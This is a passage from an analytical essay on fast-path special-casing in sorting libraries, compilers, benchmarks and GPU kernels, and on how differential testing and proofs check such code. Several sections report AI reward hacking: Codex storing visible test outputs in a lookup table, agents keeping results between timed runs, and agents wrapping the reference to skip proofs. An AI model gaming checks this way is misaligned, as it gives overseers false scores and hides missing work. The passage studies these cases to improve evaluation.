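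A mistake in another guard made that bug easier to reach. For small arrays, `qsort` is supposed to use a 1,024-byte buffer that is always available. Xi (2024), in *qsort*, explains that a typo made the code compare the array's size with 4 or 8 bytes instead of 1,024, so it requested memory for nearly every call. An overly strict guard normally only wastes time, but this one let two ordinary integers reach heapsort if memory ran out. With the intended guard, a two-element array could reach heapsort only if each element took up at least 992 bytes.

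In February 2024, a member of a security mailing list pointed out that all but one of the `qsort` tests ran only the main path. The developer Zanella Netto (2024) replied, in *Out-of-bounds read & write in the glibc's qsort()*, that he would see if he could find time to extend the tests to both paths.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Jacob Gabrielson's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, published by Amazon, argues that rarely used fallbacks often do more harm than good. In one example, which resembles glibc's `qsort`, a program calls a second memory allocator whenever the first one fails. A test can fake the failed call but can't easily recreate a machine that has run out of memory. The second allocator may fail too, or slow the machine down further. A bug in it may not surface for years, and by then the programmers will probably have forgotten how the code works. Gabrielson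 also asks why the program doesn't use the second allocator all the time if it is more reliable.

His main evidence is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds for every product, and the database that held them couldn't keep up with the queries, so the company put a cache on each web server and used the database as a fallback if the cache failed. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every web server queried the database directly, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database.

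If a cache answers a fraction $p$ of queries, losing it multiplies the load on the database by $1/(1-p)$, which is 20 when $p$ is 95%. The database would still have returned the right shipping speed for any single query, so a removal check that compared outputs would have missed the problem. Simulating the failure of one server's cache would have missed it too. As with libc++'s old quicksort, the fallback fails the criterion only if the specification covers performance as well as answers.

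Amazon prefers to make the main path more reliable or to let the caller retry. If a system needs two paths, Gabrielson recommends running both continuously, for example by getting an answer from each and choosing one at random. He accepts that programs on a single machine can often ignore these problems and crash when memory runs out.

His argument applies to code that runs only in an emergency, but most fallbacks in sorting libraries and compilers also run in normal use. Quicksort routinely handles long arrays, and a JavaScript engine interprets each function before compiling it. How often real inputs reach the general path therefore matters a great deal, but it is missing from all three readings.

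### Stored outputs in front of a compiler

A test-keyed branch can also leave the general path untested, because it intercepts the inputs that the grader runs. If the branch covers every test, the score gives no information about the general path.

The C compiler task in *SpecBench* has 46 visible tests and 299 held-out ones. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, which scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that scored 53% and 43%. The search program selected the table because it ranked candidates by their scores on the visible tests.

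Codex could have combined the table and the compiler by looking up each input in the table and compiling it only if it wasn't there. The combined program would score at least 97% on the visible tests, and perhaps more if the compiler handled any that the table missed. None of the held-out programs are in the table, so they would all go to the compiler.

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests |
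|---|---|---|
| Stored outputs only | 97% | 0% |
| Earlier compiler only | 53% | 43% |
| Stored outputs, then the earlier compiler (hypothetical) | 97–100% | 43% |

The combined program counts as legitimate under the existence reading because it has a general path, even though that path fails about 170 of the 299 held-out tests. The whole-program reading rules it out, but also rules out the earlier compiler, which was honest though unfinished work. The effect of deleting the table distinguishes them. The combined program's visible score would fall by at least 44 percentage points, and its held-out score wouldn't change.

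*SpecBench* also includes a compiler with a much better general path. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler, a program of 186,000 lines, under human supervision, using a separate suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In most of its failures, it compiled an invalid program that it should have rejected, and the other suite never tested for this. *SpecBench* counts this gap as reward hacking too, which seems too broad because the compiler stored no answers and its developers hadn't worked from these tests. Its fault is closer to Timsort's, a genuine general path that was wrong on inputs its developers hadn't tested.

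### A guard that checked three indices

In other programs the general path is fine, but the guard keeps some inputs from reaching it. One example comes from the optimization benchmark GSO. The task was to make Hugging Face's Datasets library faster at selecting rows by their index numbers. If the indices are contiguous, such as 5, 6, 7 and 8, the library can take one slice of the table, which is about 100 times faster than collecting the rows individually. The human expert's solution compares every index with a counter once, when the dataset is created. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a guard that looks at only three. For a list $a_0, \ldots, a_{n-1}$ it checks that

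$$a_{n-1} = a_0 + n - 1 \quad \text{and} \quad a_{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor} = a_0 + \lfloor n/2 \rfloor.$$

Suppose a caller asks for rows [0, 1, 2, 7, 4].

1. The list has five entries. The first is 0 and the last is 4, which equals 0 + 5 − 1, so the first condition holds.
2. The middle entry, at position 2, is 2, which equals 0 + 2, so the second condition holds as well.
3. The library takes a slice of five rows starting at row 0, which gives rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.
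4. The caller gets row 3 in place of row 7, with no error message.

The code that collects rows individually would have returned the right ones, so the program passes under the existence reading but fails under the other two. The same is true of a just-in-time compiler with a missing type check, and of Claude Sonnet 3.7's integrator, whose guard did not check the limits of integration.

GSO's tests used contiguous, reversed and random lists. A reversed list fails the first condition. If each index is an independent random choice from $N$ rows, the last and middle entries each match with probability at most $1/N$, so a random list of three or more passes with probability at most $1/N^2$. For 1,000 rows that is one in a million. But lists that people actually use may be nearly contiguous. Suppose someone takes 100 contiguous indices and swaps two at random. The guard misses the change whenever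 the swap avoids the first, middle and last positions, which happens in

$$\binom{97}{2} \bigg/ \binom{100}{2} = \frac{4656}{4950} \approx 94\%$$

of cases. A test suite with just a few such lists would almost certainly have caught the error.

The guard, which checks only the first and last indices, would be sound if the indices always increased, because $n$ increasing whole numbers can span exactly $n$ places only by filling them all. The model's code didn't guarantee that they would. GSO's organizers classify the patch as a reward hack, but nothing in the guard refers to the tests, and a careless programmer could have written it. The section on labelling studies covers GSO's detector and the heuristic solutions in *EvilGenie*.

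### How the three readings classify these faults

| Fault in the general path | Example | Readings that reject the program |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Codex's stored outputs | All three |
| Wrong | Java's Timsort; stored outputs with the earlier compiler behind them | Whole-program and removal |
| Almost never run | glibc's quicksort; Amazon's database | None, unless the specification covers inconsistent comparisons or heavy load |
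| Observably different | The order of ties in glibc's `qsort` | None |
| Wrongly bypassed | The three-index check | Whole-program and removal |

The whole-program and removal readings give the same result on every row, so these cases give no reason to prefer one over the other. Both also put Java's Timsort in the same row as a program that stores the grader's answers, so they can be used to detect errors but not to distinguish an honest error from an attempt to inflate a score.

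Case reports can't show how common each fault is. Someone has to look for a fault in code that rarely runs, and often they find it by chance. Qualys began looking only after coming across a puzzling entry in the change history of the mail program Postfix, and it did not search for real programs that an attacker could exploit through `qsort`. *SpecBench* classifies the programs its agents wrote. Deliberate exploits were rare, and far more programs had features that worked separately but failed in combination. That result comes from 30 tasks in which agents worked toward visible tests, so we can infer little from it about how often fallbacks fail in production.

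## Benchmark rulings: when special-casing with a correct general path was still disallowed

Organizers of performance benchmarks have rejected results even when they had no complaint about the output, because the extra speed appeared only on the benchmark. They had to settle such disputes long before AI models wrote code, and their rules require a speedup to extend beyond the benchmark. None of the three readings of the criterion includes that requirement.

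### SPEC's two requirements

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit whose SPEC CPU benchmarks are a standard way to compare servers and workstations. The benchmarks are programs drawn from real applications. SPEC distributes the source code, and the tester supplies the computer and compiler, so a better compiler also raises the score.

A compiler fits the formula for $P$ if we treat the programs it compiles as its inputs. The guard checks whether a piece of code matches some pattern, the fast path applies a special transformation, and the general path compiles the code as usual. "Fast" here describes the compiled program, not the compiler.

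SPEC's first suite, from 1989, included matrix300, which multiplied 300 × 300 matrices and spent nearly all its time in one small loop. Compiler writers automated blocking, the technique ATLAS uses to make better use of the cache, and matrix300 ran several times faster. The answers were correct, the compilers still handled ordinary code, and other programs that multiply matrices could benefit too. But one easily transformed loop had a large effect on the overall score. SPEC did not ban the optimization, but it dropped the benchmark from its next suite in 1992.

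SPEC objects to optimizations that help only its benchmarks, even if they generate correct code for other programs. Its rules for the 2017 suites require every performance method to "generate correct code for a class of programs larger than" the suites and to "improve performance" for such a class. SPEC admits that it is sometimes hard to distinguish optimizations that happen to help its benchmarks from those that exclusively target them.

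An optimization can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. Suppose a compiler, like program C on a smaller scale, recognizes the source code of one benchmark and substitutes a faster hand-written equivalent. Every other program compiles as before, so the compiler is correct on all inputs and passes the removal check, but no other program runs faster.

### The Intel compiler results

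In February 2024, SPEC added a note to more than 2,600 published results, according to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) first reported the change. The results came from 2022 and early 2023 versions of Intel's compiler, mostly on servers with fourth-generation Xeon processors. SPEC had ruled that the compiler sped up one benchmark, xalancbmk, by using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to perform a transformation with narrow applicability. SPEC kept the results in its database for historical reference but said it would publish no more that used the optimization. Intel told TechRadar that it respected the decision.

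Xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into web pages, is one of ten programs in each of the two integer suites. The overall score is the geometric mean of the ten speed ratios, so making one program $s$ times as fast multiplies the score by $s^{1/10}$. TechRadar cites an estimate from the website Phoronix that the optimization could raise the overall score by 9% in the suite that times single tasks and by about 4% in the one that measures throughput. If xalancbmk accounted for the whole gain, it must have run about

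$$1.09^{10} \approx 2.4 \quad \text{and} \quad 1.04^{10} \approx 1.5$$

times as fast.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares one of the flagged results with a result from a newer server whose compiler no longer had the optimization. The newer processors had nearly identical cores and higher clock speeds. They were faster on nine of the ten programs and slower only on xalancbmk.

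SPEC requires every run to produce the expected output, so the benchmark gave correct answers on its own data. Intel's compiler also had a general path, since it compiled ordinary programs without the transformation. SPEC objected that the gain was too narrow. It did not explain in the note how the transformation worked. If the transformation relied on the benchmark's dataset without checking for it, the compiled program could have been wrong on other documents, but SPEC did not state this as an objection.

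### How SPEC now identifies a "benchmark special"

SPEC (2026) released a new set of suites in May 2026, with 52 benchmarks in place of 43. In the new run rules, SPEC keeps the requirement about correct code and turns the one about performance into a ban on "benchmark specials", methods "artificially or narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark". The committee decides as follows:

1. It looks for evidence of targeting. A method counts as a special if it recognizes a benchmark by its name, path or similar information, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark's code or data, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark.
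2. It looks for a gain elsewhere. A method does not count as a special if it speeds up at least one independently written piece of a real-world program by more than 1.75%.
3. If it finds both kinds of evidence, or neither, it uses judgment. Preconditions too specific for real programs count against a method, and so does an effect too specific to speed them up. Broad use across a common class of programs counts in its favor, as does acceptance into a community compiler.

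Let $t_{\text{on}}(x)$ and $t_{\text{off}}(x)$ be the median times over ten runs of program $x$ with the method on and off. The gain in step 2 is then

$$\frac{t_{\text{off}}(x)}{t_{\text{on}}(x)} > 1.0175 \quad \text{for at least one real program } x \text{ outside the benchmark.}$$

Like the removal check, SPEC's procedure switches off the fast path, but it tests whether the speed of somebody else's program changes rather than whether the answers change.

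A requirement to benefit one outside program is easy to meet. Program C's branch for $n = 1000$ came from the tests, which is evidence of targeting. But 1000 is a round number, and if other software happened to count the primes below it, the branch would speed up that count by far more than 1.75%. By analogy with SPEC's procedure, the decision would then depend on judgment, and a guard that admits a single value would probably count against the program.

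SPEC allows some learning from a benchmark's inputs. In "peak" scores, for which testers may tune each program separately, a compiler may use a profile of an earlier run only if that run used a separate training input. Software that optimizes a program while it runs, such as a just-in-time compiler, may also observe the measured input, as long as this does not affect later runs of the same benchmark. That condition also rules out most of the hacks in *PerfAgent*, where agents kept results between timed runs.

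### The 3DMark03 dispute

A graphics driver translates a program's drawing commands into instructions for the graphics card. Futuremark's 3DMark03 benchmark measured how quickly a card drew a fixed set of game-like scenes. Futuremark's *Audit Report* (May 2003) described eight ways NVIDIA's drivers detected the benchmark and then departed from its commands.

In one outdoor scene, the driver cut off the sky just beyond the edge of the picture. The benchmark's camera follows a fixed path, so this saved work without changing what a viewer would normally see. In a space scene, the driver skipped clearing the previous frame, except when the camera showed outer space, where the stars would otherwise have smeared. In the outdoor scene, the driver also replaced the programs that draw the water and the sky with NVIDIA's own. The new water program more than doubled the frame rate on some systems, but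 neither the water nor the sky looked exactly as Futuremark had specified.

Members of Futuremark's testing program first noticed signs of the shortcuts in a developer version that let them move the camera freely. The free camera worked like a held-out test, because NVIDIA had fitted the shortcuts to the standard camera path. Futuremark then made trivial changes to the benchmark, such as swapping two registers in a shader (a small program that runs on the graphics card). After these changes, the driver failed to detect the benchmark and drew the scenes as instructed.

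On one NVIDIA card, removing detection cut the score from 5806 to 4679, a drop of 19.4%. Futuremark called this a 24.1% drop, but 24.1% is how much detection had raised the score.

NVIDIA's driver therefore had a correct general path, but some of its output was wrong. The water and the sky differed slightly even on the standard camera path, and part of the sky was missing when the camera left that path. The driver is legitimate under the existence reading but not under the other two.

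The audit also caught NVIDIA's rival ATI, whose score fell by 1.9% when its driver could no longer recognize the benchmark. According to The Register's *ATI admits it ‘optimised’ drivers for 3DMark 03*, ATI said its replacement shaders were "mathematically and functionally identical" to Futuremark's and only reordered instructions to suit its chip. If so, the driver satisfied all three readings. ATI defended the change as realistic and said it also works in games, but promised to remove it because people could use it to question the legitimacy of benchmark results.

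In May, Futuremark called the detections in NVIDIA's driver cheats and "totally different" from optimization. On June 2 it issued a joint statement with NVIDIA calling the driver's design "an application specific optimization and not a cheat". TweakPC's *Futuremark und NVIDIA* (2003) reproduces the statement. The Register's *FutureMark* (2003) noted that NVIDIA seemed to have moved away from its accusation that the benchmark was deliberately biased against its products. The Register suspected that Futuremark could not risk antagonizing such a large company.

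The new label is weak evidence that the driver was legitimate. The joint statement disputed none of the audit's findings about the images, and Futuremark still forbade any modification that changed the benchmark's workload. Weinand reported in *NVIDIA Detonator FX 45.23* that a later driver had reactivated the shortcuts, which raised the score on the same model of card from 4729 to 5715.

In September, Futuremark (2003) published rules that prohibited what both companies had done. Drivers must not detect 3DMark "directly or indirectly" or use data gathered from it. Futuremark accepts only optimizations that help applications in general and produce a picture mathematically consistent with Microsoft's reference renderer. ATI's shaders would break these rules even if they drew the picture perfectly.

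Futuremark accepted that optimizing a driver for one program may be acceptable when the program is a game. The code could be identical for a game and a benchmark, but players benefit from a faster game, while people run 3DMark03 only to learn how a card will perform on other programs.

### A phone that recognized the benchmark

The rule against detection still applies. In April 2026, UL Solutions, which now runs 3DMark, announced that it had removed certain REDMAGIC models from its rankings (*3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones*, 2026). It had tested each phone with the public app and with a private copy under another name. The tests were identical, but scores from the public app were up to 24% higher, and UL Solutions concluded that the phones recognized the app by name.

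The phones appeared to switch to a high-performance mode, similar to the "Diablo" mode REDMAGIC offers its users, rather than run faster code. UL Solutions did not complain that the images were wrong. The manufacturer replied that users should decide how to balance power and heat, and that its scores reflected what the hardware could do with features any user can turn on. Android Authority objected that the phone was not leaving that decision to the user, since it had different profiles for apps it recognized. Someone who installs an unrecognized game gets the lower speed unless they change the setting.

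Running a fixed test in high-performance mode and naming the mode beside the score would have addressed the manufacturer's point. Detecting the benchmark made the score misleading.

### The vendors' defense

Vendors have a good argument that tuning for one program is ordinary work. In the 2003 joint statement, NVIDIA said that it worked closely with game developers to optimize their games for its cards and would have preferred to do the same for 3DMark03. Futuremark acknowledged that different graphics chips run best on different code paths, and that another of its benchmarks already had separate versions for AMD and Intel processors. Forbidding all such tuning makes a benchmark worse at predicting how a well-tuned game will run, but allowing it defeats the purpose of a benchmark meant to compare how cards handle identical work.

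Compiler writers also use benchmarks to find out what to improve. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* treats this as fair as long as a wider class of programs benefits. In its tests of SPEC's 2026 suites, moving from version 20 to version 22 of the LLVM compiler changed the speed of most integer programs only slightly, but sealcrypto, which runs queries on encrypted data, sped up by almost 63% on an Intel system, 90% on an AMD one and 129% on an NVIDIA one. ServeTheHome could not tell which of dozens of compiler changes was responsible, and it says every generation of the suites tends to have one benchmark like this.

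On the NVIDIA system, sealcrypto therefore ran about 2.3 times as fast, close to the 2.4 times implied for xalancbmk under Intel's compiler. A large gain on a single benchmark is poor evidence of targeting. Determining whether an optimization targets a benchmark requires examining it or timing it on other programs. The same is true of AI-written kernels that are fast only on the shapes a search measured.

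A ban on detection does not remove the incentive to overfit either. In a comment reposted in the forum thread *Nvida cheats on benchmarks*, the game programmer John Carmack described how a driver could inspect the data for each shader to find every place where lower precision would be safe, without recognizing any benchmark. Carmack thought this would be a poor architectural decision, but that benchmark pressure pushes vendors toward it even when they avoid outright cheating.

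## Differential testing and proof: checking a fast path against a reference

SPEC and Futuremark had to decide whether an optimization helped anyone outside the benchmark, which often took judgment. Whether a fast path gives correct answers is a narrower question. If the program also has a general path, one convenient way to test this is to run both paths on the same input and see whether they agree.

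### Comparing programs instead of predicting answers

Every test needs a way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, calls this the test oracle problem. It is worst for randomly generated tests, because nobody has worked out the answers in advance.

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) tests programs by comparing them with each other. McKeeman gave the same random C programs to several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If one version crashed or printed something different from the others, he had a candidate bug. This method uses a lot of computer time but little human effort, since a person looks only at the disagreements.

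Random text is a poor test because a compiler usually rejects it at once. McKeeman therefore generated tests at seven levels, from strings of random characters to programs that resemble real ones. Even the simple tests exposed bugs. For example, one compiler crashed on the number 1E1000.

Two compilers can disagree and both be correct, because the C standard leaves some behavior open. McKeeman discarded tests that broke the standard's rules while running, and printed only a few digits of each floating-point number so that rounding wouldn't cause false alarms.

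Csmith, which Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr presented in 2011, generates random C programs that avoid undefined and unspecified behavior. Over three years, its developers reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program. The only bugs they found in CompCert, which has a correctness proof, were in parts the proof did not cover.

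### A procedure for guarded code

Differential testing needs a second program to compare against, and a guarded program already contains one. A tester can use it as follows:

1. Add a switch that sends every input to the general path $h$, so that tests can run it alone.
2. Run the whole program $P$ and the general path $h$ on the same inputs, and investigate every disagreement.
3. Include inputs on both sides of the guard. For a cutoff at size $T$, use sizes $T-1$, $T$ and $T+1$. For a guard that looks for contiguous indices, use lists that are contiguous except for one swap.
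4. Turn the fast path off and rerun the ordinary test suite.
5. Check $h$ against something independent, such as a slow and simple program, another library or a table of known answers.

Step 5 is necessary because $P(x)$ is simply $h(x)$ wherever the guard fails, so comparing the two there can't reveal anything.

*Racer* (Vu and Tan, 2026) reports a bug that shows why step 3 matters. The function hardshrink should return 0 when $|x| \leq \lambda$ and $x$ otherwise. One library's version also returned $x$ when $|x| = \lambda$, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ it returned 0.5 for an input of 0.5. Random inputs almost never hit that value.

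Testing only inputs near the boundary isn't enough, though. Suppose the author of program C had mistakenly written the guard as $n \geq 1000$ instead of $n = 1000$. The program would still pass at 999, 1000 and 1001, because there are no primes between 997 and 1009, so 168 is still the right answer. It would first fail at 1010.

Program D fails step 2 on all three visible tests because its stored answers differ from those of its general path. At $n = 500$ both return the same wrong count, so only an independent check can reveal the error. Program C, as originally written, passes every step.

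Step 4 is only as reliable as the test suite. A tester can check the suite by breaking the general path on purpose and seeing whether any test fails. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) does this for GPU kernels, using 124 rules to introduce faults and measuring how many a benchmark's tests catch. A failure at step 4 also needs interpretation, since libc++'s sort might fail too if the switch removed the code for its smallest pieces.

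### Forcing a just-in-time compiler to change paths

The interpreter is a just-in-time compiler's general path, but turning compilation completely on or off tests only two of the ways a program can run. If a program makes $n$ calls and the engine can interpret or compile each one, there are $2^n$ combinations, all of which should give the same output. A program with 20 calls has more than a million combinations.

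Li, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating JIT Compilers via Compilation Space Exploration*, built a tool called Artemis to explore these combinations in Java. Artemis doesn't modify the engine. It adds code to a test program that should leave the output unchanged but affects what the engine compiles. In one case it worked like this:

1. A random generator wrote a short program that printed a number. The program finished before the engine compiled anything.
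2. Artemis added a loop that called one method 9,676 times with a flag set, which made the method return immediately. It also added an empty loop inside another method.
3. The engine compiled the first method on the assumption that the flag was always set.
4. The program cleared the flag and made the real call. The assumption failed, so the engine deoptimized.
5. The program printed a different number from the original. While optimizing, the compiler had moved an instruction that writes to memory into an inner loop, which ran it too many times.

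Li and colleagues reported 85 bugs in the just-in-time compilers of three widely used Java engines, and developers had confirmed or fixed 53 of them by April 2023. In an extended version of the work, Li, Jiang and colleagues applied the method to JavaScript and in seven days found four cases of incorrectly compiled code in the engines that Safari and Firefox use.

Other software with several guards has the same problem. A fast path may work when it handles a whole task but fail when it takes over from another path partway through.

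### Comparing AI-written patches with the developers' own

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. An AI tool writes a patch for each issue, and the benchmark runs the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compares 877 passing patches from three tools with the developers' patches.

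Running all of the projects' tests showed that 68 of the patches were wrong. Wang and colleagues then used their method, PatchDiff, in which a language model reads both patches and tries to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. They ran each test 20 times with each patch to filter out unreliable tests. PatchDiff found a difference in behavior for 260 patches, or 29.6%.

One of these patches was for SymPy, an algebra library. When automatic evaluation was off, SymPy rejected ordinary points because it wrongly treated their coordinates as imaginary. The AI tool's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. The patched code accepted ordinary points and passed the benchmark's tests, but it also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. PatchDiff's test created such a point, which the developers' version correctly rejected.

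Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51. They estimate that about 11% of all the accepted patches were wrong, which raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points. The 51 undecided patches limit how much one can conclude from disagreement with a reference. The developers' patch is one acceptable fix, and an issue report often allows others.

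### Choosing shapes for kernels

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested 15 correct kernels and nine with deliberate faults of a kind that language models make. Some ran on a GPU, and the rest were Python stand-ins. Sarkar ran each kernel on 30 random cases per number type, with shapes that included awkward sizes such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025, and compared the outputs with a reference computed in 64-bit precision. This caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones.

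The most informative fault is in a kernel for softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The kernel works on blocks of fixed width and has to pad a row that doesn't fill one. It should pad with $-\infty$, because $e^{-\infty} = 0$ adds nothing to the sum. The faulty version padded with 0, so each padded place added $e^0 = 1$. If the row is (0, 0, 0) and the block has four places, each output is 1/4 instead of 1/3. A row of 256 fills its block exactly, so its output is correct.

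Sarkar's tests caught this fault in none of 10 cases with only regular shapes, and in 6 of 10 with boundary shapes. A companion study, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026), compared seven ways of choosing inputs. Boundary shapes detected 78% of faults with no false alarms on correct kernels. Extreme values detected 99% but had a 94% false-alarm rate.

Sarkar also reports that a fixed-shape check passed all nine faulty kernels, but this result is less convincing because the paper doesn't give the check's settings and some of the faults are large at every shape. For example, one kernel leaves out a factor of 0.5 and so returns twice the right answer, which only a very loose tolerance would allow.

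### When the tolerance is wrong

KernelBench, a widely used benchmark that asks AI models to write kernels matching PyTorch operations, has a softmax task with a tolerance loose enough to accept wrong outputs. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) examined this task in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*. It uses rows of 393,216 random numbers between 0 and 1, so no correct output can exceed $e/393{,}216$, or about 0.000007, but the benchmark allows an error of 0.0001. A kernel that fills its output with zeros therefore passes. A kernel that skipped half the positions and another that stored every value one place too far to the right also passed.

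In this case, a check that each row adds up to 1 would reject the zeros without a reference program. Barr and colleagues list a related method, metamorphic testing, which checks whether the output changes as it should when the input changes. For example, shuffling an array of numbers shouldn't change the result of sorting it. Such checks are useful for step 5 of the procedure because they don't depend on the general path.

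KernelBench also rejected correct kernels. When Martínez and Sorensen submitted a textbook matrix multiplication for a task with sums of about a million products, its outputs differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. The kernel added the products from left to right, while PyTorch used another order. After they changed the kernel to track its rounding errors, the largest difference fell to about 0.03.

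A better tolerance depends on the calculation. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) runs the reference in both 32-bit and 64-bit precision to estimate the expected rounding error, then allows a kernel about four times the difference between the two results. Careful checking can be slow. In *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), checking the outputs of one library's kernels took a median of about 80 times as long as running them, though still only milliseconds per call on the faster of two GPUs.

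Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tried to avoid arguments about tolerance by using checks that don't need a tolerance, such as whether a kernel gives identical results on repeated runs. They tested 2,638 AI-written kernels from a public dataset and reported that 39.5% failed. Most of these failed because of one check, which feeds in infinities and NaN, the marker for an undefined result such as 0/0. The reference passes these values on, while many kernels replace them with ordinary numbers. Without that check, the failure rate falls to 8.7%.

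The 39.5% figure therefore holds only if $S$ covers inputs that contain infinities or NaN. Covering them is reasonable for a drop-in replacement, since a NaN often signals an error elsewhere, but few people would call a kernel that fails only on those inputs broken for ordinary use. Shah and Shrestha also inferred from the speedups recorded in the dataset that the kernels had passed their original tests. When they examined 31 disputed kernels by hand, they judged 16 broken, 8 dependent on the tolerance and 7 outside the scope of the check. The 8.7% figure is the safer estimate of the share of kernels that were clearly wrong.

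### Faults that a comparison would miss

Vu and Tan checked 2,408 kernels from production libraries and found 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown. They then asked how many of the 82 an ideal differential tester could catch if it had an independent reference, started from settings that trigger the bug, and tried every possible input.

| Main reason tests miss the bug | Bugs | Ideal tester would catch |
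|---|---|---|
| It needs a rare input value | 7 | 7 |
| It depends on leftover memory or on settings that tests don't vary | 11 | 0 |
| The kernel writes outside its output array | 6 | 0 |
| The error is smaller than the tolerance | 6 | 0 |
| Other, such as untested paths and timing errors between threads | 52 | 40 |
| Total | 82 | 47 |

One kernel had to recover a variance $v$ from the stored value $r = 1/\sqrt{v + \epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The right formula is $1/r^2 - \epsilon$, but the kernel added $\epsilon$ instead, so its answer was too large by $2\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, the error is 0.00002, which a test with a tolerance of 0.0001 would miss. Another kernel computed all 64 of its outputs correctly and then wrote 4,032 more values past the end of the array.

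Ordinary tests also often lack an independent reference. Vu and Tan found that some existing tests shared the faulty logic of the code they tested. Guarded code is especially prone to this because the same programmer often writes both paths and may misunderstand the task the same way both times. A faulty helper function that both paths call can also make them return the same wrong answer.

### What a proof costs

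Vu and Tan found these bugs with a tool, Racer, that runs kernels on symbols instead of numbers. If one kernel computes $(x+y)^2$ and another computes $x^2 + 2xy + y^2$, Racer subtracts one formula from the other and simplifies the difference to zero. This proves the kernels are equal for every $x$ and $y$, and the comparison needs no tolerance because the algebra is exact.

Racer proved agreement for 1,698 of the kernels, each in at least one configuration, and found no sign of a bug in their other configurations. It could not run 499, for reasons such as unsupported instructions. On a sample of 40 kernels that it could prove, it took an average of six seconds per kernel. Each proof covers only one set of shapes and launch settings, so if a guard depends on shape, a proof for a shape on one side of the guard does not cover shapes on the other.

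Other tools make different compromises. Volta (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) can always decide whether two kernels in a certain well-defined class are equivalent, but it detected only 9 of Racer's 82 bugs, largely because many of the kernels used instructions it doesn't support. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) proved that 74% of AI-written kernels for KernelBench's simplest level were free of memory errors and conflicts between threads, taking about three minutes per kernel. According to Martínez and Sorensen, it proved that the kernel computed the right function for only 14%.

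Martínez and Sorensen went further by having AI agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language in which a program includes its own specification and proof. The agents produced machine-checked kernels for all 100 tasks at that level. Once the right library routines existed, a new kernel took about 60 to 150 lines, but building those routines was most of the work and sometimes needed human guidance. A few technical lemmas about where resources are visible in the GPU's hierarchy remain unproved, and the kernels are not yet as fast as hand-tuned ones.

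For most of the tasks, the proof shows that the kernel would be correct if it calculated with exact real numbers, but it doesn't limit rounding error. The matrix multiplication that differed from PyTorch by 53.5 meets the same specification as the version that differed by 0.03, so numerical accuracy still needs testing.

A proof also guarantees only what its specification states. Some of the agents tried to avoid the work, for example by submitting a wrapper that called the PyTorch reference. Martínez and Sorensen banned such solutions, searched the code for commands that skip a proof, and had a person review each result. A specification is usually easier to review than a kernel, because it is shorter and several kernels can share it.

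### Correct code with an unexplained branch

If the fast path matches the reference on the tested inputs, and the reference is correct on them, then the fast path is too. A proof can extend this result to every input. But neither testing nor proof shows why a branch is there. Program C, for example, could be proved correct for every input, because a computer can easily verify that there are 168 primes below 1000.

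Matching outputs also don't show how a program got its answer. A kernel may return the right matrix product by calling a library routine that the task forbids. *KernelAudit* checks for this by replacing the routine's result with random noise while the kernel runs. If the final output changes, the kernel depends on the routine. The auditors must then check the task's rules, because the same routine may be forbidden in one task and allowed in another. Six existing validators don't all make these distinctions well, and each rejected between 5.2% and 12.2% of the kernels that passed the audit.

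Agreement between the two paths also doesn't show whether a speed gain is general. Program C's paths return the same number at $n = 1000$, but the program runs faster only for that input. A tester can discover this by using the switch from step 1 to time the program with the fast path on and off at many values of $n$, including values the author didn't know would be tested.

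## Audits of AI-written GPU kernels on fixed shapes

KernelBench, the standard benchmark for AI-written kernels, tests and times each kernel at one shape, which the model knows in advance. A kernel that works only at that shape can therefore get a full score. Since 2025, researchers have audited kernels that scored well on KernelBench and found that some gave wrong results at other shapes, while others did not perform the required computation at all.

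### How KernelBench scores a kernel

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, set 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. Each task gives the model a reference program in PyTorch and a function that generates its inputs, including their exact dimensions. Scoring then works like this:

1. The model submits a replacement program with its own kernels.
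2. The benchmark runs both programs on five random inputs. The outputs must agree within a tolerance, which was 0.01 in the original version.
3. If they agree all five times, the benchmark times both programs. The speedup is the reference's time divided by the replacement's time.

The main score for $N$ tasks is

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : \text{kernel } i \text{ is correct and its speedup exceeds } p\,\},$$

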